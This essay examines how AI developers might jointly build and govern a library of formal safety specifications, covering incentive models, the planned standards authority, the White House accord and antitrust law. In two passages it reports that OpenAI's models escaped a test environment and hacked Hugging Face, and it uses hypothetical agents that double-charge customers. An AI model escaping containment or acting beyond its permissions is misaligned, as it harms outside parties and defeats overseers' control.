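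The companies first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that this plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the companies then decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A news aggregator's October claim that a joint body had already launched is unconfirmed.

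Li Jia (2026), in a Chinese summary of The Information's report for the news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of what the authority would do:

- support outside testing of models before deployment
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- work out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments
- accredit independent auditors.

These functions, especially certification, overlap with the library's needs. An accredited auditor could check A's event mapping and confirm which version of the payment rule its monitor enforces. But none of the reported functions involves writing formal specifications, so the authority would be more useful to a library for requiring conformance than for writing the rules.

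In September, the working group still had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources. The founders had not settled membership either. Li reports that they expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of evaluations, though the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had already accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel".

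The choice of leaders would also affect the authority's independence. The people being considered for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs the nonprofit evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, whom Li describes as a board member of OpenAI's foundation and an adviser to CAISI. Both have relevant expertise, but if the authority had to judge OpenAI, Christiano would need to give up one role or stay out of some decisions. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

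The biggest gap is enforcement. Stan reports that the authority's powers had not been set out, and without government oversight it would lack the legal backing that makes FINRA's penalties effective. The founders could partly make up for this by signing contracts that let the authority publish violations or impose fines. They would have to sign before a serious violation, because the company at fault would have little reason to agree afterwards.

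The companies have a separate agreement with the White House that may move faster. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. If the authority launches in early 2027, the first auditors will start work before it can accredit them. They may also have to judge each company against its own standards, a situation a shared library is meant to improve.

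### Incidents that prompt revisions

Whoever runs the library will need to hear about failures at companies that use it. A working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 100 member organisations, has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) to collect such reports. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, subject to legal and security limits. They would also have 72 hours to notify customers of a credible data exposure. The exchange would look for patterns across incidents and publish recommendations.

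Suppose B discovers on a Monday that its agent has paid several hotels twice. Under these deadlines the exchange would have B's report by Friday, and it might notice that A had reported the same problem a month earlier. The same problem at two unrelated companies would suggest a fault in the shared rule rather than in B's software. If the reports included the sequence of events, with customers' details removed, the library's maintainers could respond quickly. They could replay the sequence against the formula, confirm that the monitor should have blocked the payment, and add the sequence to the rule's test records.

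SAFE is still a proposal that the Linux Foundation has put out for comment. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft it. Hugging Face has direct experience of an AI safety failure, since OpenAI's models hacked it after escaping a test environment. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers of AI agents, don't belong to the alliance. Unless they join or agree to report anyway, the maintainers would have to learn about their failures from the companies' own announcements or from the victims.

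## Why would a developer contribute, and why might it refuse?

Suppose B's engineers design the numbered-confirmation repair after their agent pays several hotels twice. B must then decide whether to give the repair to the library and whether to run the library's version of the rule itself. B might contribute the formula but keep using an older rule because changing its logs is expensive, or it might install whatever the library publishes and never contribute anything. Contribution and adoption fail for different reasons, so it helps to model them separately. The numbers in both models are illustrative.

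### Contribution

Suppose five developers would use a new entry. One of them does all the work of writing it, building its test records and answering reviewers, which takes 10 units of effort. The finished entry is worth 4 units of effort to each of the five, including its author.

The developer who writes the entry loses 6 (4 − 10), while the group of five gains 10 (5 × 4 − 10). Every developer would like the entry to exist but would prefer somebody else to write it, and if all five wait, nobody will.

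If n developers split the cost equally, each gains 4 − 10/n, which is positive once n is at least 3. A library can therefore be funded even with some free riders: three developers could pay for the entry and come out about 0.7 ahead each, while the other two pay nothing and gain 4 each. But if one of the three drops out, the remaining two lose 1 each, which is a good argument for membership fees that companies commit to in advance.

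Small contributions don't need cost sharing. If B already has the log of a double payment, turning it into a test record might cost 1, less than the 4 B gets from a better rule. A library that relied on goodwill would probably receive plenty of corrections but few new entries.

A developer will still write a whole entry alone if it gets more than 6 in benefits that the other four don't share. There are four likely sources:

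- Influence over the text. If B writes the repair, the entry will probably fit the confirmation numbers that B already logs, and A will have to change its system instead.
- Cheaper audits. B's engineers know the rule and have the evidence ready. Other adopters will save on audits too, so only B's head start counts here.
- Reputation. B can tell customers that it wrote the rule its rivals follow.
- Recruitment. Specialists in formal verification may prefer an employer that lets them publish their work.

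If these are worth 3, 2, 1 and 1 to B, the total is 7 and B gains 1 overall. Influence complicates this because it can harm the other developers. If B's choice of format makes each of them worse off by 1, the entry is still worth 3 to them. If it makes each of them worse off by 5, they would do better to ignore the entry.

### Adoption

Adopting an entry costs a developer 8, which covers the event mapping, the monitor and the bookings that the monitor blocks by mistake. Each adopter, including the developer itself, adds 3 to the entry's value for everyone who uses it because, for example, more adopters find more errors and make the rule more familiar to auditors and customers. With k adopters, the net value to each is 3k − 8.

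| Number of adopters | Net value to each |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5 |
| 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 |

A developer that adopts the entry alone loses 5, so nobody goes first. Once all five developers have adopted it, any one that drops it gives up 7, so they all keep it. Either situation can last for years, although all five prefer the one in which everyone has adopted the entry.

Developers could avoid the risk of adopting the rule alone if each promised to adopt it once at least two others made the same promise. A large customer could also start adoption by requiring the rule. If its business is worth 6 to any developer that adopts the rule, a lone adopter gains 3 − 8 + 6 = 1. The customer could drop the requirement once three developers had joined, because each would then gain from adoption without the customer's business.

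The model's conclusions depend heavily on its assumption that a developer that stays out gets nothing. Suppose instead that the rule makes agents slower, and one holdout can win customers worth 9 from its four slower rivals. Adopting would bring it only 7, so it stays out. The other four can make the same calculation, so general adoption doesn't last. Conditional promises are no longer enough, because each developer does better by breaking its promise once the others have kept theirs.

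The developers would then need penalties, or at least a way to find out who is cheating. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argue that developers should be able to check that their competitors follow best practices and don't cut corners. They expect claims that outsiders can verify to reduce the pressure to cut corners, but say governments and standards organisations would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. A formal specification would make cheating easier to define but would not penalise it.

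A developer would probably gain little by refusing the payment rule, since one extra tap on a large purchase is unlikely to drive many customers away from developers that adopt it. It is more likely to gain by refusing a rule that delays the release of a new model.

### What companies have done with software and standards

Research on open-source software supports the idea that private benefits motivate contributors. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), Lerner and Tirole argued that programmers contribute partly to show their skill to future employers, and that companies contribute when they sell something that goes with the free software. Cedar is an example of the company motive, because AWS sells a permissions service built on it.

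The contribution model may be too pessimistic because it gives an entry's author the same benefit as everyone else. Frank Nagle's *Learning by Contributing* (2018) compared companies that contributed to Linux with companies that only used it. He estimated that contributors got up to twice as much productive value from using it, which he attributed to what they learned. If writing an entry doubled its value to the author from 4 to 8, the author's loss would shrink from 6 to 2. Something similar could well happen with specifications, because anyone who writes the payment rule has to work out what counts as a payment.

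Companies also choose what to give away. In *Selective Revealing in Open Innovation Processes* (2006), Joachim Henkel surveyed developers who adapt Linux for use inside devices and reported that their firms published about half of the code they wrote. AI developers would probably contribute general rules and withhold the ones that reveal most about their products. A library could still work, since it already leaves each developer's event mapping private.

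This evidence applies better to monitors and test tools than to the rules themselves, because open-source software helps a company do something it wanted to do, whereas a safety rule may stop it from making a sale.

*Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985), the classic analysis of adoption, shows that an industry can get stuck with a worse standard when companies are unsure what the others want. If the companies know one another's preferences and all want to switch, they don't get stuck. In the five-developer example, the first could adopt the rule at a temporary loss, confident that the others would gain by following. So the bad outcome in the table depends on the developers' doubts about one another. A developer that had adopted the rule would remove some of that doubt by publishing how many weeks of engineering it took and how many bookings were lost.

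The driving standard ended up much narrower than Intel had proposed, even though an Intel employee was the group's first chair. A developer that contributes to gain influence, and values that influence at 3 before the first meeting, should therefore probably expect less.

### What a developer could lose

To propose the repair to the payment rule, B has to explain why the old rule is inadequate. The most convincing evidence is B's own log, which shows that its agent paid twice and how the agent retries after a slow reply. Competitors could learn something about B's design from the log, and journalists could learn about the incident. B could replace the log with an invented record with the same sequence of events, but then reviewers couldn't tell whether the problem had ever occurred in practice. Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020 that developers share more information about incidents,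 including through collaborative channels. More than six years later, the SAFE exchange is still a proposal, so developers are evidently very reluctant to share this information.

Investigations may add to a developer's reluctance to contribute. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter article, reports that the US Federal Trade Commission is examining how OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies disclosed and contained incidents involving their agents. The commission reportedly plans to compel testimony from executives and from METR, which audited several of the incidents. In response, company lawyers may well tell engineers to put less in writing, and outside reviewers may become more cautious too.

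A published rule also gives injured customers a standard for judging a developer. Suppose A promises "appropriate confirmation" for large payments, and its agent charges a customer $300 twice. A can argue about what "appropriate" means. But if the library has published the repaired rule, the customer's lawyer can run A's log through a monitor and show the court exactly which payment broke the rule. A's position would be even worse if it had helped write the rule and then not installed it.

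Avoiding common rules gives a company little protection from liability. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no reliable radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but the court decided that a whole industry could be careless. By the same reasoning, following the library's rule would not be a complete defence, but it would be useful evidence that a developer had taken reasonable care, and a precise rule makes such evidence harder to dispute. Liability should therefore make developers more willing to contribute if they expect to conform, and less willing if they don't.

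The engineering work is easier to estimate. For the repaired rule, A has to add confirmation numbers to its logs, change its event mapping, rerun the test purchases and handle customers who need to confirm again after a failed payment. Much of this work is the same whether A handles a thousand bookings a day or a million, so it is a greater burden for a small developer.

Some developers would also worry about losing a selling point. If B's agent already prevents double payments and A's doesn't, B may not want to give A the formula. But customers can't easily confirm B's advantage while both companies advertise "safe payments". With a common rule, B could publish that its monitor blocked 2 payments per million last year and let no double payments through, and ask A for the same figures. (These figures are also invented.) B would also keep its better event mapping and its more experienced engineers.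 A common measure may therefore help a developer with a real lead, but it would hurt one whose lead is mainly advertising.

Slower releases are probably the most serious barrier. Updating a mapping for a new payment tool might take a day or two, but checking every system that a new model's agents can reach might take weeks, and rivals could release their models in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026) describes a claim by subscribers that cites a July statement in which the leading laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If that is accurate, the laboratories believe they are in the version of the adoption model where a holdout wins customers, at least for model releases.

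### Gomez and the "cartel"

A large developer might contribute to a shared specification to gain influence over its text. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, worries about that kind of influence. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI needs guardrails, but he calls it "a cartel by any other name" when a few dominant companies write them for the whole world while also deciding how fast the technology advances.

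He gives two historical examples. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three credit-rating agencies without publishing criteria by which others could qualify. These agencies took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated, and later gave their highest rating to subprime mortgage securities. In 1985 European car makers obtained an exemption from competition rules after arguing that cars were so complex and so critical to safety that manufacturers needed to control who sold and serviced them.

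Gomez simplifies when he writes that there were still only three rating agencies after 25 years. The commission had recognised several others in between, and mergers brought the number back down. His main point still holds, because a company that wanted to enter the market had no published test to pass.

Both examples are mainly about who may certify or service a product, so they apply more to an organisation that accredits auditors than to a collection of formulas. A library could avoid the rating agencies' problem by letting anyone read the rules, propose changes and run the tests, but it could still favour large companies in less obvious ways. If the biggest developers write the payment rule around records that only they keep, a small competitor is free to use the rule but may not be able to afford to. According to Li Jia, people in the industry similarly fear that the planned Standards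 Authority for Frontier AI could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who may find it hard to take part in writing the standards.

Cohere competes with the companies Gomez criticises and would have to pay to follow their rules, so he isn't neutral. His examples are therefore worth checking, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives. Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, report that he wants solutions to come from the public and government, in consultation with industry. A library could move in that direction by giving votes to customers and independent researchers.

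The large developers can partly answer Gomez by saying, fairly, that they are filling a gap the government left. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in response to a proposal by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that his company would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work. Li also reports that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. But Gomez's concern is about who writes the first version, and that would still be those three companies.

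### Zuckerberg's refusal

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejects any industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta argues that no public or private body should govern AI and that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, calls safety an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves. Li reports that a White House plan for a joint public and private regulator stalled after both men publicly objected.

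There are good arguments for Meta's position. A company that controls its own rule can correct it quickly without asking a committee, and an error in the rule does not spread to competitors. The company also knows its own system best.

But the people harmed by an agent may not be its developer's customers. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face had no say over OpenAI's internal rules. Separate rules also don't help customers compare agents, and they can fail when agents from different companies deal with each other, as with the two cars whose developers assumed different braking limits. Making each company responsible works best if outsiders can tell when a company has failed, which requires at least a common definition of failure.

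Zuckerberg's refusal also seems to have limits. In September, Meta and Nvidia both signed the White House accord, which commits the companies to meeting regularly to develop safety standards and best practices.

In *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) argues that technology executives are too competitive to form a cartel like OPEC. That comparison fits an agreement to slow AI development better than it fits a specification library. OPEC's members limit how much oil they sell, whereas developers that share the payment rule can sell as many bookings as they like. The library also doesn't need every developer to join. In the adoption model, four developers gain 4 each without the fifth, as long as staying out doesn't let the fifth take their customers.

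### Outside pressure

Laws, customers and insurers can all change these calculations, but most of the existing pressure rewards a company for having the right documents.

**European standards.** A company that follows an EU-recognised ("harmonised") standard is presumed to comply with the AI Act. That can be very valuable to a company that would otherwise have to prove each point separately. The presumption applies mostly to "high-risk" uses, which include screening job applicants but not booking hotels, so A and B would gain little from it.

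The presumption applies whether a standard is formal or written in prose. Several of the standards in preparation cover risk management and quality management, where a company's evidence is largely its procedures and records. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. A monitor could use those logs, but a company can meet the logging requirement without writing any formulas. The incentive for formal specifications would be strong only if a harmonised standard named one as an accepted way to meet a requirement.

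**American state laws.** Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, has compared the new state laws. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Developers can write their frameworks entirely in prose, so California's law mainly rewards documentation rather than formal specifications. Its reporting requirement could help a library indirectly, since a developer that has already reported an incident to the state has less reason to hide it from the library's maintainers.

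Illinois's law is more promising because the audits happen every year. Suppose a shared specification lets an auditor replay a year of logs automatically and cuts the cost of each audit by 2. A developer would recover its adoption cost of 8 in four years, even if no competitor used the same specification. The saving depends on how much of the audit can be automated. Software can check whether agents stayed within their permissions, but a person has to judge whether managers took a warning seriously. The law makes formal specifications more attractive but doesn't require them, since developers could also pass an audit with ordinary documents.

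**Customers.** Tam advises companies that buy AI to review their contracts with developers for safety and reporting obligations, consider restricting AI systems' permissions, and have a way to suspend the systems. Permissions are among the easiest things to specify formally. A hotel chain that uses B's agent to pay suppliers could write version 2 of the payment rule into its contract and make B pay for any violation. Both sides would then know exactly what counts as a breach. Customers reward a formal specification most directly, because they lose money when the rule fails and can switch to another developer.

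Most customers won't have the expertise or the bargaining power to do this. They are more likely to send developers a questionnaire, which rewards good answers. Banks and government departments could go further, and if several asked for the same version of a rule, smaller customers could copy their contracts.

An insurer could charge less to cover an agent that follows the payment rule, and could use the monitor's log to decide whether a policy covers a loss. Before offering a discount, it would need evidence that agents following the rule cause fewer or smaller claims. A new library has no claims history, so early discounts would be guesses. Until that history exists, an insurer may be satisfied with a certificate or a description of the developer's controls.

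Six large AI companies signed a White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* sets out the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls over its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that tests those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no government agency to supervise it. It has no detailed technical standards, no testing methods and no requirement to publish the audits. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote Trump telling reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other". The four layers don't provide for that, because each company is to hire its own auditor and report to its own board. To police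 each other, the companies would need a common rule to apply.

AI Central argues that the accord mostly benefits the companies that signed it. The accord's text allows that lawmakers may later turn the four layers into law. According to AI Central, every signatory already has such controls, while smaller competitors would have to build them. This gives the signatories a motive to shape the details and a clear motive to prefer requirements they already meet, though it doesn't show that they signed to gain this advantage.

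On 3 December the signatories agreed on deadlines for external auditors and for minimum internal standards. CNA reports that they would also aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, the day the internal standards are due. A company can meet all of these commitments with appointments, meetings and written policies, so the accord currently rewards documentation.

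One commitment is closer to something a program could check. By 31 December, the companies are to announce a process for controls that, among other things, ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A formal version would be the rule about reachable systems, with a list of forbidden machines replacing "unexpected". Each company would have its own list, but all six could use the same formula, and their auditors could run the same checker on each company's network configuration. But the companies have less than two months between the meeting and the January deadline, so each is more likely to write down its existing controls in its own way.

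## Does competition law allow rivals to write safety specifications together?

Competing developers can usually write a rule like the folder rule together without breaking competition law, as long as outsiders can take part and nobody has to adopt the result. The law becomes a serious obstacle when a specification shuts out a competitor's product or determines when companies may release their products. No court has ruled on a library of this kind, so this account of how the law applies to AI specifications is analysis rather than settled law.

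### Price agreements and product standards

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves ("per se"). If A and B agree to charge at least $5 per booking, a court won't listen to evidence that $5 is a fair price or that the money pays for better safety. Courts treat an agreement that each will handle at most 1,000 bookings a day the same way, because limiting supply is another way to raise the price.

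Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They usually treat joint standards this way because such standards often help competition. A common payment rule lets customers compare two agents, and a small developer can use a rule that it couldn't have afforded to write. But the US Supreme Court has pointed out that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. Judges therefore need to know who wrote the standard, how they wrote it and how it affected the market.

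EU law makes a similar distinction, as a case about diesel cars illustrates. Diesel cars use a fluid called AdBlue to clean their exhaust. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed on the sizes of their AdBlue tanks, and so had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, but did not fine Daimler because it had reported the cartel. The Commission did not object to the companies standardising the tank's filler neck or developing dosing software together.

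A shared definition of a payment resembles the filler neck, but a promise among developers not to offer stronger protection than the shared rule requires would resemble the agreement on tanks. A library should therefore state that its rules are minimum requirements.

### How members can misuse a vote

The best-known American case on misusing a standards process is *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. The code allowed steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires in buildings, and Indian Head wanted it to allow plastic conduit too. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed only a majority vote at the association's 1980 annual meeting.

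Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied's own recruits included sales agents and a sales director's wife. The steel companies paid the recruits' expenses, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, and if all 230 recruits voted against it, they cast more than half of the opposing votes.

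The association's board decided that the steel companies had got around its rules without breaking them. A jury nevertheless held Allied liable for $3.8 million in lost profits, tripled by law to $11.4 million. Allied argued that it was only trying to influence governments, which companies may lawfully do together. The Supreme Court held that this defence does not protect a company that has a financial interest in a standard and votes on it in a private association of market participants, at least for harm that the standard does in the market by itself.

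An AI library that let anyone join on the day of a vote would be open to the same tactic. To prevent this, the library could give each company one vote, close the list of voters several months before a vote, and require written technical reasons for rejecting an expert group's proposal.

Disputes can also arise after a vote. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers, including an executive at one of Hydrolevel's competitors, helped produce an official letter that cast doubt on the safety of Hydrolevel's boiler device. The competitor used the letter to discourage customers from buying the device, and the Supreme Court held the society itself liable. If A's engineer also helps maintain the library, that engineer shouldn't decide alone whether B's event mapping conforms.

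### What the 2004 Act protects

Congress reduced the risk for standards bodies in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a standards body's work on a standard, including revising and interpreting it. If the body notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting, a successful plaintiff can recover from it only actual losses, rather than triple that amount. The Act does not protect setting prices, dividing up a market, or exchanging cost and sales information that the standard doesn't require.

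To qualify, an organisation must be open, balance interests, follow due process, have an appeals process and decide by consensus. A library that copied Mathlib, where one maintainer makes the final decision, might therefore fall outside the Act. A foundation with balanced voting and an appeals panel would have a better chance of qualifying.

The Act's limit on damages does not cover the companies that take part. If an unlawful standard cost a competitor $10 million, the organisation would owe at most $10 million, plus interest and costs, but the developers behind the standard could still owe $30 million. Running a specification library therefore carries less financial risk than being one of its leading contributors.

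### The EU's four conditions

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more specific. A standard normally doesn't restrict competition if it meets four conditions:

- Open participation. All competitors in the affected market can take part, and voting rights follow objective, non-discriminatory criteria.
- Transparency. Outsiders can find out in good time about planned, current and finished work.
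- Access. Anyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
- Freedom not to comply. Nobody who helps write the standard has to follow it.

A standard that misses a condition isn't automatically illegal, but the companies have to assess its actual effects. The guidelines also allow a smaller group at the start if this speeds up the work and every competitor can join in at major milestones. So a few large developers could draft a library's first entries, as long as they opened the process soon afterwards.

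Some ways of getting developers to adopt a rule conflict with their freedom not to comply. If each developer promises to adopt the payment rule once two others have promised the same, they have an agreement to comply, and penalties for dropping out would make it stricter. A customer can create a similar incentive by putting the rule in its own contracts, without any agreement between competitors.

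### The 2026 debate

The American debate in 2026 has mostly been about slowing AI development, and only part of it applies to specifications. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the government in his essay of 12 September to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as the *Los Angeles Times* (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The government would not need to join the conversations.

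Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. According to Huamani (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, they accept that any company may slow down by itself but object to rivals agreeing to do so. Much of their case rests on public statements by the companies' leaders on the day of the essay. Public approval of an idea is fairly weak evidence of an agreement, and the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies had made commitments to one another.

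Officials have been unenthusiastic about a waiver. A legal analysis on Mondaq quotes FTC chair Andrew Ferguson: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said that AI is not exempt from existing laws. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same period, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September, also suggested that existing law allowed enough room for such work, and offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern.

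At that point no laboratory had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes their request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. That goes far beyond both Amodei's narrow waiver and what a specification library would need.

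Kanter is probably right about the folder rule, but his answer doesn't help a company lawyer decide whether a particular meeting is legitimate. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that this uncertainty already prevents useful work. It cites testimony by the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He said antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation, in which one company trains a model on another's outputs. The article's writers helped develop a legislative proposal on the subject, so they have a stake in the argument, but the testimony is specific.

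The agencies can give a company their view of a plan in advance, though Just Security notes that this often takes months. That is too slow for researchers who have just found a dangerous flaw, but the delay matters less for a library, whose founders could submit their charter and voting rules before they start. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes allow more joint safety work than one might conclude from the debate over a waiver.

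Agencies can also issue general guidance, as the Justice Department and the FTC did in 2014 when they stated that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing legitimate information about cyberattacks. The statement covered technical material, such as an attack's signature, not prices, customers or business plans. By analogy, B could give a library the sequence of events in a double payment, with the prices and customers' details removed. Such statements can influence judges but don't bind private plaintiffs or state governments, which is partly why Congress followed the 2014 statement with a law in 2015.

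Woodward said in September that the administration was considering updating the 2014 statement to cover AI. No update seems to have appeared by 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still presented the need for clearer guidance as an open question. Companies also lack general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, because the agencies withdrew theirs in December 2024. A public consultation on replacing them closed in May 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

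Frequent changes at the top of the antitrust division make its future position harder to predict. In April its acting head, Omeed Assefi, told Semafor he was open to "creative solutions" (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). Woodward had taken over by September, and President Trump has nominated Adam Candeub for the job, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

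### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff want to settle part of the question by law. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July, would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law:

- exchanging information or assistance about a listed AI security risk
- agreeing to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI in order to reduce such a risk, after written notice to the Justice Department.

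The listed risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor or control it. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the activity had another purpose. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to increase the risks overall.

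The bill would help a library less than its supporters imply. The sponsors' announcement, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), quotes a Google vice president saying the bill would let companies collaborate on "much-needed standards and benchmarks", but standards appear nowhere in the bill. Developers might be able to present the folder rule as a way to keep control of an agent. The payment rule would be harder to fit, because the list of risks doesn't include charging someone twice for a hotel room. A developer that contributes mainly to gain influence or cheaper audits could also have trouble meeting the purpose test.

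The bill's safeguards are also uneven. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists price-fixing and boycotts among the things the bill doesn't protect, but the bill's text expressly excludes them only from its protection for exchanging information. An agreement to fix prices would be very unlikely to pass the purpose test anyway, but an agreement to limit the use of a competitor's model might pass. The notice to the Justice Department would be confidential, so the competitor might not learn of the agreement until it took effect.

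An earlier version, which Representative Bob Latta proposed in June as an amendment to a House bill, required notice to the FTC as well as the Justice Department (House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026)). Another, Banks and Schiff's amendment to the Senate's defence bill, in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), dropped the requirement to notify the FTC. Both amendments protected the exchange of information to coordinate a delay, and the July bill also protects the agreement itself.

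Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation. The separate bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July (PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)*), and its companion went to the House Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914 (119th)*). Developers have to work under existing law until Congress passes new legislation.

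### Three entries, three levels of risk

Suppose the five member companies of a library are considering three entries. The legal risk increases the more their agreement controls what competitors can sell, rather than just describing behaviour.

| Entry | What the members agree on | Probable treatment by a US court | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent writes only inside its assigned folders | The meaning of a rule that each company may adopt or ignore | Rule of reason, with clear benefits | Low |
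| An agent conforms only if A's checker has approved its payments | A tool that every conforming company must get from A | Rule of reason, with close attention to the companies it excludes | Moderate to high |
| No member releases a model until a majority of members approves | When each company may sell its own product | Possibly illegal per se | Very high |

The file-access rule lets each developer choose its own folders, prices and release dates, and anyone can write a checker for the formula. The members' meetings carry more risk than the text, since engineers who compare logs may also compare costs or launch plans. The members could reduce it by circulating agendas in advance, publishing minutes and keeping commercial information out of the test records. They should also let non-members comment, because even a simple definition can favour one company's tools. If "write" covered only calls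 to a dedicated file tool that company A sells, a competitor whose agent types commands into a terminal might be unable to conform.

Under the rule that requires A's checker, B's agent would appear non-conforming to customers even if B's own checker gave the same verdict on every record. A could charge its four competitors a high fee, delay their access or learn about their products from the logs they submit. If most large customers demanded conformance, B could lose much of its business by refusing to pay, even though the rule is officially voluntary. The risk would be highest if A had hidden a patent during drafting, or had filled the meeting with its own voters as Allied Tube did.

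A formal specification makes this problem easier to avoid, because its meaning doesn't depend on any one program. The library could accept any checker that gives the right verdicts on the library's test records and has passed an independent review. If A's patent covered every practical checker, A could disclose the patent before the vote, promise in writing to license it on fair terms, and abstain. A free licence would be better, because companies can argue for years about what "fair" means.

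Suppose the members vote jointly on releases, and B finishes a new model two months before anyone else. B's four competitors all gain if it waits, and any three of them can block the release by citing safety. Even an honest vote to block makes customers wait for a product that B would otherwise have sold them. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat agreed slowdowns as restrictions on output or innovation. The members could argue that the vote is a necessary part of joint safety testing and that a court should weigh its benefits. A Just Security article that favors allowing such cooperation argues that public-safety arguments do badly even under the rule of reason.

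The Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* supports their pessimism. The society had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was itself dangerous, and left that question to Congress. A release vote depends on a similar argument, that the race to release models is dangerous. This may well be true, but a court could refuse to consider it and leave the question to Congress again.

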